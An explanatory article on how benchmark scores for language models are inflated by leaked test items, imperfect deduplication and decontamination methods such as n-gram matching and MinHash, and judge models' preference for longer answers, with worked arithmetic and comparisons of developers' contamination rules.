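# Why benchmark scores mislead: leaked test questions, weak deduplication and the preference for long answers

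## What a benchmark score is and three ways it can be too high

A benchmark, in AI research, is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. The word comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a surface from which surveyors measured heights (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*). Developers run their models on a benchmark and publish the percentages, and readers tend to assume that the model with the higher percentage is better. The models discussed here are mostly language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text how to continue a text, and so how to answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. Other evaluations have no answer key and rank models by which of two answers a person or another model prefers. Both kinds of evaluation can overstate a model's ability.

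### From test items to a percentage

GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school mathematics, consists of short word problems, each with a number as its reference answer. The model writes out a solution, and a program compares the final number with the reference. The item scores 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, and the benchmark score is the average of the item scores. For coding items, the reference is usually a set of tests that the model's program has to pass. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, distinguishes the phenomenon that GSM8K is meant to capture (multi-step mathematical reasoning) from the task (answering the word problems) and the metric (exact match). Exact match is the most common metric, used at least in part by 81.3% of the benchmarks in the review.

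The score on those word problems matters mainly as evidence of how well the model would do on problems it hasn't seen. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The model's ability is then its average score over that population, and the benchmark score is an estimate of it. For items scored 0 or 1, an observed score s on n items has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n). A score of 64% on 1,000 items therefore has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 61% to 67%.

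*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for this inference to be sound. The test items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. There must also be enough items, drawn independently from the same distribution as the new problems. Old and new problems can differ in distribution even without a leak. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark built from AIME, a mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a model handles large numbers. Leaked test items break the independence condition, and a bigger benchmark reduces the standard error but not the error from a given share of leaked items.

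### From votes to a rating

Many requests, such as writing a letter of complaint or summarizing an article, have no reference answer, so evaluators compare models' answers with each other instead. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website of the same name where a visitor types any question, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of the answers, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users between April 2023 and January 2024. Visitors bring their own questions, so there is no fixed list of items to leak. The risk of contamination in fixed benchmarks was one of the reasons for building the site.

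The simplest summary of such votes is a win rate, the share of its comparisons that a model wins. But a win rate depends on the opposition, and a middling model that mostly meets weak ones will look strong. Chatbot Arena therefore fits a Bradley-Terry rating. Each model m gets a number ξ_m, and the probability that m beats another model k is

P(m beats k) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_k − ξ_m)).

A model has a predicted 50% chance of beating one with an equal rating, 73% with a lead of 1, and 88% with a lead of 2. Only the gaps between ratings matter, so adding 100 to every rating leaves the predictions unchanged. The fitting procedure looks for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) points out that the Elo ratings of chess players use the same model. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the method assumes that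 the sample of comparisons is unbiased and that a chain of match-ups links every model, directly or indirectly, to every other.

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often use a judge model instead, a language model that grades the answers of others. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with GPT-4 among its judges, as a scalable approximation of human preference. For example, in an experiment in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each summarised the same 200 articles. A judge model received an article with two of the summaries, labelled A and B, then picked the better one and graded its preference as slight, clear or decisive. It judged each pair in both orders, to guard against a bias toward whichever summary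 comes first. Six pairs of models, 200 articles and two orders make 2,400 verdicts per judge.

### Three sources of inflation

The first source is contamination, the presence of test items, or of equivalent text, in a model's training data. Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, much the longer stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across web pages, books and code. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks on which the model earns a reward for success. The developers of the model Olmo 3 publish its training data, with separate datasets for each stage, and *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports equivalents of test items in both. Contamination can happen without cheating, because benchmarks are on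 public websites, people copy and discuss them, and the programs that gather training text collect the copies. A model trained on an item and its answer may be able to reproduce the answer without working it out.

Developers know about the problem and clean their data, but the cleaning is incomplete. Deduplication removes texts that repeat one another within a dataset, and decontamination removes training texts that match known test items. Both usually look for shared wording, such as a run of 13 consecutive words. They can therefore miss a semantic duplicate, which is a training example worded so differently from a test item that the match is hard to detect, even though learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. Spiesberger and colleagues collected semantic duplicates of items from two coding benchmarks out of Olmo 3's data and ran a range of published filters over them.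 No single filter removed more than 6.5%. This was a hard test because Olmo's developers had already decontaminated the data, presumably removing some of the duplicates that were easier to catch, but a model is trained on the duplicates that remain.

Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content warrants, and it affects scores based on votes rather than answer keys. In the experiment on summaries, the longer of two summaries won about 74% of the decided pairs, and winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. The 74% alone does not prove a bias, because a longer summary may cover more of the article. Training can also pass the bias on to models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) recounts that longer answers are over-represented among the preferred answers in post-training datasets, and that optimising a model on these preferences makes its answers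 longer still. The model can then gain votes by writing more, even if its knowledge has not improved.

### The arithmetic of leaked items

For contamination a very simple model already gives useful numbers. Suppose that a share f of the items has leaked, and that the model scores p_m on those (m for memorised) and p_g on the rest (g for generalisation). The observed score is the weighted average

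observed score = f·p_m + (1 − f)·p_g.

Without the leak the model would have scored p_g throughout. Subtracting that leaves

inflation = f·(p_m − p_g).

If f = 0.1, p_m = 1 and p_g = 0.6 on a benchmark of 1,000 items, the model gets all 100 leaked items right and 540 of the other 900, so it scores 64% when its true score is 60%. The four-point gap is more than two and a half times the standard error of a 64% score on 1,000 items, so a 95% confidence interval around the published score would exclude the true one. The same leak inflates a better model's score less, because p_m cannot exceed 1, and a model that truly scores 90% gains at most one point.

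Researchers who have the training data can measure a counterpart to the formula. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, call it the estimated performance gain, which is the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the items that appear clean. In the notation above, that difference is f·(p_m − p_g). It is hard to decide which items count as leaked, because an item may appear in the training data whole, in part, or once among more than a trillion words and word fragments, and f depends on the threshold chosen.

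*When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) extends the same weighted average to the case where the evaluator deletes suspect items and scores the rest. In the paper's tests on an artificially contaminated model, a detector set to wrongly flag 10% of the clean items still missed about 14% of the leaked ones. At those rates, the evaluator in the example keeps 810 clean items and 14 leaked ones, and the score is 60.7%, which is close to the true score. If half the items are leaked instead of a tenth, the evaluator keeps 450 clean items and 70 leaked ones, and the score is 65.4%. That is much better than the unfiltered 80%, but still over five points too high.

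This arithmetic holds only if leaked items do not help the model answer the other items. Spiesberger et al. and Chai et al. both found that they can. When they do, p_g is too high and the formula understates the inflation.

The formula also requires leaked and clean items to be equally hard, and they may not be. *Excess Separability* (2026) argues that easy items are plausibly more likely to recur online because they are shorter and more formulaic. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in the training data. Suppose the 100 leaked items in the example are easy, and the model would have solved 80 of them unaided. Its true score is then 62%, so the inflation is two points, half what the formula gives. To correct for this, *Excess Separability* proposes estimating each item's difficulty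 from the results of reference models that predate the benchmark or have verified clean training data, then comparing suspect and unsuspect items of matching difficulty. The two failures bias the estimate in opposite directions, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone which is larger.

### Level, comparison and trend

The harm an inflated score does depends on how the reader uses it. Someone deciding whether a model is good enough for a job needs the absolute score, so they will overestimate the model by the full amount of the inflation.

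Even without leaks, scores can change when the ranking of models does not. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a well-known image-classification benchmark, by following the original procedure. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images but ranked in the same order. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to small differences in how the images were collected rather than to years of tuning against the old set, because newer models showed a smaller gap. Scores from judge models can also differ while the ranking stays nearly the same. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific requests, three judge models ranked 1,602 runs in nearly the same order, but their average marks differed by a full point. Two of the judges scored two of the nine models above 8, while the third scored none that high.

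Most readers, though, want to compare two models, and Miller says that a score usually has no inherent meaning outside such comparisons. A leak that raises both scores equally leaves the difference between them unchanged, but one that raises only one score can reverse the order. The model from the example, whose true score is 60%, would score 64% and rank above an uncontaminated model with a true score of 62%. Leaks do seem to raise some models' scores more than others. *CleanScore* (2026) reports that when Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote new problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty, accuracy fell by up to 8% for some model families and hardly changed for others. The gaps that decide a ranking are often smaller than that. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, reports that a 2-point gap on a few thousand items is frequently within sampling noise. It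 also re-analyses one public ranking and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

Length bias distorts preference ratings because they are based entirely on comparisons between models. The bias cancels out among models that write equally long answers. But a model that writes longer answers than its rivals gets a higher rating than its content merits, unless the rating formula includes terms for length and formatting, as some have since 2024.

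A leak's effect on the trend in scores depends on whether the leak grows. A constant leak slightly hides progress. If a tenth of the items are memorised throughout, a true gain of ten points shows up as nine. A growing leak can raise scores even when models haven't improved. Three successive models that would each score 60% on unseen items would score 60%, 64% and 68% if none, a tenth and a fifth of the items had leaked. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes the result as a divergence between the apparent rate of progress on a benchmark and actual progress in the underlying skill. There is reason to expect leaks to grow, because copies of a popular benchmark spread while its items stay the same, and training datasets have grown by a factor of thousands since 2020, according to figures that Spiesberger and colleagues cite. Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably contributed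 to the rise in GSM8K scores over the years, but they don't estimate how much.

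## Duplicates in datasets and how deduplication works, 2018 to 2022

Several years before chatbots came into wide use, researchers found that repeated data distorts test results. At the time, they usually tested a model by collecting one large dataset, splitting it at random into a training set and a test set, and reporting the score on the test set. If the dataset contains the same file or photograph twice, one copy can end up in each set. The model can then get that test item right because it was trained on the same item.

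### Copies in code, images and web text

Programmers often copy files from other projects, so datasets of code contain many duplicates. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) measured duplication in ten public datasets whose creators had already tried to remove exact copies. Two files counted as duplicates if they shared most of their names and literal values, even if the comments or spacing differed. Surplus copies made up 4.7% to 68.7% of the files, depending on the dataset.

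To measure how duplicates affect scores, Allamanis trained a small language model to predict the next token (a word, symbol or word fragment) in JavaScript code. The model correctly predicted 17.7% of identifiers, the names programmers give to variables and functions, on a test set that included duplicates of training files. Without those duplicates, it predicted 8.6%. Accuracy over all tokens fell much less, from 55.1% to 49.1%, presumably because brackets and keywords are easy to predict even in files the model hasn't seen. Larger versions of the model gained more from the duplicates, so a comparison on such data can favour the model that memorises more of its training data.

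Whether a duplicate belongs in the test depends on what the model is for. Allamanis gives the example of a tool that restores readable names in obfuscated code. Its users will repeatedly feed it the same copied libraries, so a realistic test should contain them. A test for an autocomplete tool should leave duplicates out, because a programmer who reuses a file pastes it in rather than typing it.

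Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, looked for duplicates in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two image-classification benchmarks with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images each. They used a neural network to find the most similar training image for each test image, then checked the closest pairs by hand. About 3.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of the CIFAR-100 test images had duplicates, mostly in the training set. Most of these came from the same photograph with a different crop or different colours, which a pixel-by-pixel comparison would miss. ResNet-110, a standard image classifier, misclassified 26.1% of the whole CIFAR-100 test set but only 2.9% of the test images with a duplicate in the training set.

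Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicates with new images and tested six models again. Error rates rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. The only change in ranking was that two models swapped places on CIFAR-10. The duplicates probably don't explain the whole rise. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, the formula f·(p_m − p_g) gives an inflation of about 2.3 points, but the measured rise was 3.2, so the new images may have been harder than the ones that stayed in.

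Duplicates don't always matter this much. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports that removing near-duplicates from the test sets barely changed an image model's scores. This is consistent with the formula, because the inflation is small if few test items have duplicates or if the model would have got those items right anyway.

Web text has the same problem. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched for duplicates in four text datasets, each with a validation set (data held back from training to check the model). They found near-duplicates in the training set for 4.6% of validation examples in C4, a large collection of web pages, and 14.4% in RealNews, a collection of news articles, although the creators of both datasets had already deduplicated them with simpler methods. One 61-word sentence advertising wedding designs appeared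 61,036 times in C4's training set and 61 times in its validation set.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Transformer-XL, a language model trained on a dataset of news sentences, had a perplexity of 10.1 on validation examples with a near-duplicate in the training data and 23.6 on the others. Its perplexity on the full validation set was 21.8, about 8% better than on unseen text. A second experiment suggests that the gap doesn't arise only because duplicated text is easier to predict. When the team trained new models on deduplicated versions of C4, perplexity stayed about the same on the unique validation examples but rose on the duplicated ones. Both experiments measured text prediction, and Lee and colleagues did not test whether duplicates raise scores on question-answering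 benchmarks.

### Exact hashing and suffix arrays

The simplest way to deduplicate is exact hashing. A hash function turns any text into a random-looking number, which is always the same for the same text. The program computes the hash of every document and keeps only the first document with each hash. This takes a single pass through the data, but changing one character produces a different hash, so a copy with a new date at the top survives. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares exact matching with a method that tolerates small differences. Among 13,197 real questions to a chatbot, exact matching flagged 5.81% as duplicates, while the more tolerant method flagged 31.32%.

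Hashing whole documents also misses a passage that appears in two otherwise different documents. Lee and colleagues found such passages with a suffix array, which is an alphabetical list of all the endings of a text. For the word "banana" the list is

a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana.

Two neighbouring entries, "ana" and "anana", both begin with the repeated string "ana". Repeats always end up next to each other, so a program can find them by comparing only neighbouring entries. Lee and colleagues joined an entire dataset into one long text, built its suffix array, and looked for neighbours that began with the same 50 or more tokens. They then removed the repeated passages. The process takes time proportional to the length of the text.

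The 50-token threshold misses duplicates of shorter texts. In the dataset of news sentences, 90% of the examples had fewer than 50 tokens, so two identical ones would not count as a match. The threshold also misses copies of a long passage if small edits break the matching text into shorter runs. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, showed that a model can still learn from such copies. They put ten copies of a 100-token passage into the training data of a language model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), then measured how well they could tell from the model's predictions that it had trained on the passage. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ten exact copies scored 0.90 and a single copy scored 0.59. When nine of the ten copies each had four evenly spread tokens replaced, which was enough to get past a 50-token filter, the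 score was still 0.87.

Such copies also occur without anyone planting them. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the repeated passages they examined in The Pile, a widely used training dataset, also had a version with at most four tokens changed.

### MinHash and banding

To find near-duplicates, a program needs a measure of how similar two documents are. The usual choice is to list the n-grams in each document, which are its runs of n consecutive words or tokens, and compute the Jaccard similarity of the two lists:

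s = (number of n-grams in both documents) / (number of n-grams in at least one of them).

Identical documents have s = 1, and documents with no n-gram in common have s = 0. Small edits lower s quickly. A 100-word text has 96 runs of five words. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 91 of the 101 distinct runs and s is 0.90. Changing three words that are spread out lowers s to 0.73, and changing six lowers it to 0.52.

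Computing s for every pair of documents in a large dataset is infeasible, since five billion documents make more than ten billion billion pairs. MinHash, a method from 1997, makes the job feasible. It applies a hash function to every n-gram in a document and keeps only the smallest result. Each n-gram in a pair of documents is equally likely to produce the smallest result overall, and the two documents' minimums match if and only if the n-gram that produces it is in both, so the probability of a match is s. Repeating this with, for example, 112 different hash functions gives each document a signature of 112 numbers, and the share of positions where two signatures match estimates s.

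Comparing every pair of signatures would still take too long, so the program divides each signature into b bands of r hashes. It then sorts the documents by the contents of each band, and two documents become a candidate pair if they agree on every hash in at least one band. The chance that they agree on all of one band is s^r. The chance that they fail to do so in every band is (1 − s^r)^b, which means that the pair is caught with probability

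1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) used 14 bands of 8 hashes. At s = 0.8, the chance that two texts agree on any given band is 0.8^8, or about 0.168. The chance that they agree on none of the 14 is 0.832^14, or about 0.08, so the program catches 92% of these pairs. It catches 77% at s = 0.75 and only 5% at s = 0.5. In the example above, it would almost certainly catch the text with one changed word but miss the one with six changed words more than nine times out of ten.

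Other choices of b and r move the curve or make it steeper. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 hashes, as did the developers of the dataset in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023). *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which presents a collection of Somali web pages, uses 16 bands of 4. The formula gives these catch rates:

| Setting | Hashes per document | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
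| 14 bands of 8 | 112 | 5% | 77% | 92% |
| 450 bands of 20 | 9,000 | under 0.1% | 76% | 99% |
| 16 bands of 4 | 64 | 64% | over 99% | over 99% |

The developers of the last setting use it only to find candidate pairs. They then compute each pair's exact similarity and treat the two documents as duplicates only if s is at least 0.8. Lee and colleagues also ran a second check on their candidates, while Penedo and colleagues accepted every match. After matching, the program typically groups documents into clusters, adding a document if it matches any member, and keeps one from each cluster.

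MinHash compares whole documents, so it can miss a test question copied into longer pages. Suppose a 100-word exam question appears word for word on two 1,000-word web pages that have nothing else in common. The pages share 96 of almost 1,900 distinct runs of five words, so s is about 0.05 and MinHash will practically never pair them. A suffix array would find the repeated question.

### Why the number of copies matters

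A model is much more likely to memorize a text that it has seen many times. Carlini, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), using GPT-Neo, a family of language models trained on The Pile. They gave each model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 50 tokens, about 25 words. The share of passages completed rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies. Models rarely completed passages that appeared only a few times, but the version with 2.7 billion parameters, given 150 tokens to start from, completed 53.6% of those that appeared about 100 times. A tenfold increase in model size added about 19 percentage points to the share completed.

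A model can continue some passages, such as a list of consecutive numbers, without having seen them before. To check for this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2, a similar model trained on different data. It completed about 6% of them, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of GPT-Neo's completions came from memorization. The link between copies and memorization was less regular in T5, a family of models that learn by filling in gaps in text. T5 memorized passages with around 140 copies more often than passages with slightly more, apparently because many of the 140-copy passages were mostly blank space.

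In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) let models generate text freely and counted how often passages from the training data appeared. A passage that occurred ten times in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a passage that occurred once. A model trained on deduplicated data produced about 20 times less copied text than one trained on the original data.

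Deduplication reduced memorization less for the most frequently repeated passages. Carlini and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with and without deduplication. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, removing repeated 50-token strings cut memorization from 3.6% to 1.2%. Above roughly 100 copies, it made no difference. They argue that no filter fast enough for such large datasets catches every copy, so many near-copies of a very common passage remain.

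Weak deduplication can therefore inflate a benchmark score in two ways, which correspond to the two parts of f·(p_m − p_g). It can leave test items in the training data, which raises f, the share of leaked items. This happened in the early studies, where duplicates ended up on both sides of a split. It can also leave many copies of a leaked item, which raises p_m, the score on leaked items. In the earlier example, where a tenth of the items had leaked and the model knew them all, the score was four points too high. If the model had seen each leaked item only once, and this raised its accuracy on those items from 60% to 65%, the score would be half a point too high. The 65% is only an illustration, since reciting 50 tokens is not the same as answering a question. Later researchers planted test items in training data to measure the effect on scores directly.

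Even perfect deduplication would only remove repeated text from the training data, leaving one copy of each leaked test question. Removing that copy requires comparing the training data with the benchmark, a step called decontamination.

### What large open datasets do now

By 2022 deduplication was close to standard practice. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports that all but two of the publicly known larger language models either used some form of it or had too little documentation to tell. The methods have changed little since then. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes a multilingual training dataset, uses the same 14 bands of 8 hashes as Penedo and colleagues and also checks that the estimated similarity is above 0.8.

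*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the model of that name, describes what is probably the largest published effort among these. The model's developers started with 38.7 billion web pages that had passed basic quality filters. Exact hashing removed 67% of them, leaving 12.8 billion. MinHash, followed by a check of exact similarity, removed 23% of the remainder, leaving 9.8 billion. A version of the suffix-array method then cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, which made up 14% of the remaining text.

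Some copies will have survived even this. The developers ran MinHash separately on 32 parts of the dataset, so it did not compare near-duplicates in different parts. Many word problems are also under 500 bytes long, and copies of these can remain on pages that otherwise differ. The developers then deliberately repeated the pages that a classifier rated highest, up to seven times. The classifier's training examples of good text included collections of questions and answers, so a page with a leaked test item could plausibly be among those repeated.

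Storage is one reason to deduplicate a dataset in parts. *LSHBloom* (2024) estimates that a MinHash index of five billion documents needs 277 terabytes. *DataComp-LM* (2024) tried both MinHash and suffix arrays for its dataset but settled on a Bloom filter, a compact table that records which pieces of text have already occurred and occasionally marks a new piece as a repeat.

More deduplication doesn't always produce a better model. Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, from 96 snapshots of the web taken over about a decade. They first removed duplicates across all the snapshots, which deleted up to 90% of the data in the oldest ones. Models trained on the result scored little better than models trained on the data before deduplication. Deduplicating each snapshot separately worked better, so they used that method. A page that stayed online for years can therefore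 appear in FineWeb once for every snapshot that captured it.

Penedo and colleagues attribute the result to text quality. In an old snapshot, the text they kept had more advertisements and keyword lists than the text they removed. But they judged the models by their average score on eight benchmarks, and leftover copies of test items would also have made the lighter deduplication look better.

### Comparing embeddings

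The text-matching methods described so far all depend on shared wording. An alternative is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar texts or images get similar numbers. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Comparing embeddings can catch a translated or reworded text that shares no five-word run with the original, though a later section shows that reworded test items often go undetected.

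In 2019, Barz and Denzler used embeddings to find duplicate images. They checked the pairs by hand because a simple similarity cut-off that caught most of the duplicates would also have caught many pairs of different images. Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in *FineVision*, where they compared 17 million training images with the images in 66 benchmarks. They flagged every training image with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to a test image. They left the flagged images in the published dataset because a high similarity does not prove that a test item has leaked. For example, the same picture may come with a different question.

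For text, *From Amateur to Master* (Neema, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) used embeddings to remove every passage with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to anything in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. The dataset consisted of machine-written textbooks totalling about 32 million tokens. Olmo 3's main pretraining dataset is almost 200,000 times larger, and an embedding filter would have to run a neural network over all of it, whereas MinHash needs only simple arithmetic. Olmo 3's developers would also have to choose a similarity cut-off while being able to check only a tiny sample of the matches by hand. If they set it too low, they would remove ordinary explanations of the subjects that the benchmark tests.

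## Matching training text against test items, 2019 to 2026

Decontamination searches the training data for test items, which are few and known. The developer breaks every test item into n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, and stores them in an index that lists the items containing each n-gram. A program then reads through the training data once and looks up each of its n-grams in the index. The index stays small however much training data there is. A benchmark of 1,000 items with 50 words each has only 38,000 runs of 13 words. When the program finds a match, the developer can delete the matching text, delete the whole document, or leave the data alone and flag the test item.

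The main choice is n, the length of the n-gram. Short n-grams match by accident. Singh and colleagues give the example of "to make every square inch of the", a phrase in GSM8K that can also appear on unrelated pages. Long n-grams miss copies with small edits. If a copy of a 40-word problem replaces words 10, 20 and 30, the longest run of unchanged words is ten, so a 13-word rule misses the copy and an 8-word rule catches it.

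The results depend heavily on this choice. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) reports that, for one dataset, the share of training documents counted as contaminated was 3.48% with n = 9, 1.32% with n = 10 and 0.54% with n = 11. Increasing n by two words therefore reduced the measured contamination by more than four fifths.

### Changing rules, from GPT-2 to Llama 3

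In 2019, OpenAI measured the overlap between GPT-2's training data and common language-modelling test sets but did not filter it out. Its researchers stored the training data's 8-word runs in Bloom filters and looked up the runs from each test set. On average, 3.2% of a test set's runs also appeared in GPT-2's training data. The same test sets shared an average of 5.9% of their runs with their own official training sets, so GPT-2 had, if anything, less of this kind of help than models trained on those sets.

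OpenAI tried to remove the overlaps before training GPT-3 (2020). The filter looked for shared runs of 13 words and cut out each match along with the text around it. A bug left some matches in place, and by the time the researchers found it, retraining was too expensive. They disclosed the bug in the GPT-3 paper and tried to estimate its effect on the scores. They flagged every test item that shared a run of words with the training data, using a run length of 8 to 13 words depending on the benchmark, and compared the model's score on all items with its score on the unflagged ones.

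This rule was deliberately broad. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it flagged over 90% of the items in some benchmarks. Three of these benchmarks were reading tests, where each item consists of a passage and a question about it. When OpenAI's researchers checked a sample by hand, they found the passages in the training data but not the questions and answers. GPT-3 had probably been trained on the passages, which may have helped it a little.

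OpenAI changed its method again for GPT-4 in 2023. It took three random substrings of 50 characters from each test item and counted the item as contaminated if any of them appeared in the training data. This takes little compute, but the result depends partly on chance. If the training data contains half of a long item word for word, the chance that at least one substring falls in that half is roughly 1 − 0.5³, or 88%. If it contains only a tenth of the item, perhaps the part with the answer, the chance is about 27%.

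Google and Meta moved from a yes-or-no rule to measuring how much of an item appears in the training data. For PaLM, Google counted an item as contaminated if over 70% of its 8-grams appeared there. For Llama 2, Meta measured the share of an item's tokens that lay in matching runs. A run could include up to four mismatched tokens, so a copy with a few changed numbers could still count as one long match. Singh and colleagues proposed counting only the longest matching run, to avoid adding up stock phrases from unrelated pages.

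These measures can disagree widely about the same item. Suppose an item has 50 tokens, and the training data contains a run of 12 of them on one page and a separate run of 9 on another. With n = 8 and no mismatches allowed, the results are:

| Measure | Who used it | Result for the item |
|---|---|---|
| Any shared n-gram | OpenAI, for GPT-3 | Contaminated |
| Share of n-grams that match | Google, for PaLM | 7 of 43, or 16% |
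| Share of tokens in matching runs | Meta, for Llama 2 and Llama 3 | 21 of 50, or 42% |
| Share of tokens in the longest run | Singh and colleagues | 12 of 50, or 24% |

The item is contaminated under GPT-3's rule but falls far below the cut-off under PaLM's. Contamination rates from different developers can therefore be compared only if the developers used the same rule.

For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta went back to matching exact runs of 8 tokens but chose a separate cut-off for each benchmark, based on how much the flagged items seemed to raise the score. It still could not produce a usable estimate for MMLU or for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, because so many items matched that too few clean ones remained for comparison.

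### Comparing all items with the clean ones

OpenAI's comparison for GPT-3 became the second standard method. It needs no retraining, and it estimates how far off a benchmark score is. The most thorough study of it is by Singh and colleagues, who had access to the training data of four versions of Meta's Llama 1 and three versions of Pythia, a family of open models trained on The Pile. They applied every measure in the table except the yes-or-no rule to 13 benchmarks.

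Each measure gives every test item a contamination score between 0 and 1, and the researcher has to choose a threshold above which an item counts as contaminated. Singh and colleagues tried many thresholds for each model and benchmark. For each one they computed the estimated performance gain (the full score minus the clean one) and divided it by its standard error:

z = gain / (σ / √N),

where σ is the standard deviation of the item scores on the full benchmark and N is the number of clean items. They kept the threshold with the largest z. Dividing by the standard error penalises thresholds that leave only a handful of clean items, where a large gap could easily be chance.

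For the biggest Llama model, with 65 billion parameters, the estimated gain from contamination was 18 percentage points on HumanEval, 25 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and at least 10 on three other benchmarks, including MMLU. The Pythia models, which are smaller, gained roughly 2 to 8 points. The difference is partly because Llama's training data contained more of the test items, but the Llama models also gained more for each percent of the benchmark that had leaked. Singh and colleagues conclude that many developers had underestimated the effect of contamination because their rules missed too many leaked items. Rules that counted only matching runs longer than 8 tokens missed leaks on almost every benchmark, as did rules that ignored runs occurring only a few times in the training data.

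A strict matching rule understates the problem because it leaves leaked items among those it treats as clean. Suppose 300 of 1,000 items have leaked, and the model gets 90% of those right and 60% of the rest. It scores 69%, nine points too high. If the rule flags only 100 of the leaked items, the remaining 900 still include 200 that leaked. The model gets 600 of those 900 right, or 66.7%, so the estimated gain from leakage is 2.3 points instead of nine. When a developer reports that removing contaminated items barely changed the score, the reason may be that few items leaked or that the detector missed many of them.

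A loose rule, by contrast, can flag many items that give models no measurable advantage. On COPA and SIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, some measures flagged up to about half the items, but none of the models did measurably better because of them. On GSM8K, the loosest settings flagged up to around 90% of the items, again with no significant gain for Pythia. The share of flagged items alone is therefore weak evidence that scores are inflated.

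Some of the large gains may also be overestimates. Singh and colleagues searched for the threshold that showed the clearest effect, and picking the best of many noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the effect. The comparison is only a correlation, since the flagged items may have been easier from the start. Big Bench Hard is a plausible example. The best threshold for the 65-billion-parameter model was 0.05, so an item counted as contaminated if a single matching run covered more than 5% of it. The benchmark combines many kinds of task, each with its own stock wording, so such a low threshold might partly separate easy tasks from hard ones.

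In HellaSwag, a model has to pick the most likely ending of a short text, and the evaluator compares the probabilities that the model gives to the possible endings. Singh and colleagues suggest that any familiar phrase in the correct ending could raise its probability, even if the phrase came from an unrelated page. They doubt that such matches should count as contamination.

So the true inflation on HumanEval could be higher or lower than 18 points. Missed leaks lower the estimate, while easier flagged items and the choice of threshold raise it. Training the same model with and without the items would measure the inflation directly, but this is very expensive for large models.

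### K2-Horizon's pipeline

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes decontamination in unusually complete detail. It is the technical report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The K2 Team trained four of the models on 22 trillion tokens each. The pretraining data includes about 10 trillion tokens of machine-written text. Test items can enter such data through web pages that quote them, exercises that a model has written from benchmark problems, or public datasets that include test sets.

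The team adapted an open tool from the Allen Institute for AI, the developer of Olmo 3. The tool works as follows:

1. It splits each test item into a question, an answer and, where there is one, a passage. A document that copies only the question then scores lower than one that copies everything.
2. It indexes the 8-token runs of the questions. The tool's default is 5 tokens, but the team wanted fewer accidental matches.
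3. When a training document contains an indexed run, the program extends the match token by token to see how far the copy goes.
4. It scores the overlap from 0 to 1, giving extra weight to rare n-grams and demanding a closer match from short items.
5. It removes the whole document if the score is 0.85 or higher.

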